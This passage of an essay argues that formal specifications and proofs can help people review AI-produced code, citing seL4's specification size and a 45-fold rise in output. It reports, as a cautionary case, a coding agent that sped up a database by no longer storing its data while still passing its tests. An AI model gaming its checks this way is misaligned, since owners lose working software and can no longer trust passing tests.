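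Succinct still found this much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand. It also had Claude build a document that put each theorem's Lean code next to an English version, which made the review faster. So H can fall too, though probably more slowly than the cost of proofs.

It would also be unfair to attribute all of this work to verification. In an earlier piece mentioned in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica described a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed all its tests. Even if they didn't want a proof, its owners needed to state that the database must keep its data, as they would have for a human programmer who took instructions too literally. Tolmach and Klaus add that a formal model is useful even without a finished proof, because developers can test the real program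 against it.

Whether people can keep up with reviewing specifications depends mainly on how much shorter they are than the code. The seL4 kernel's specification has 4,900 lines, more than half as many as its C code. Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines of code a day in 2024 and now produces 4,500 with AI, matching Anthropic's 45-fold increase. At seL4's ratio, that code would need about 2,500 lines of specification a day, more than anyone could review carefully. The no-crash theorems, by contrast, have a one-sentence specification that stays the same length however much code the engineer produces.
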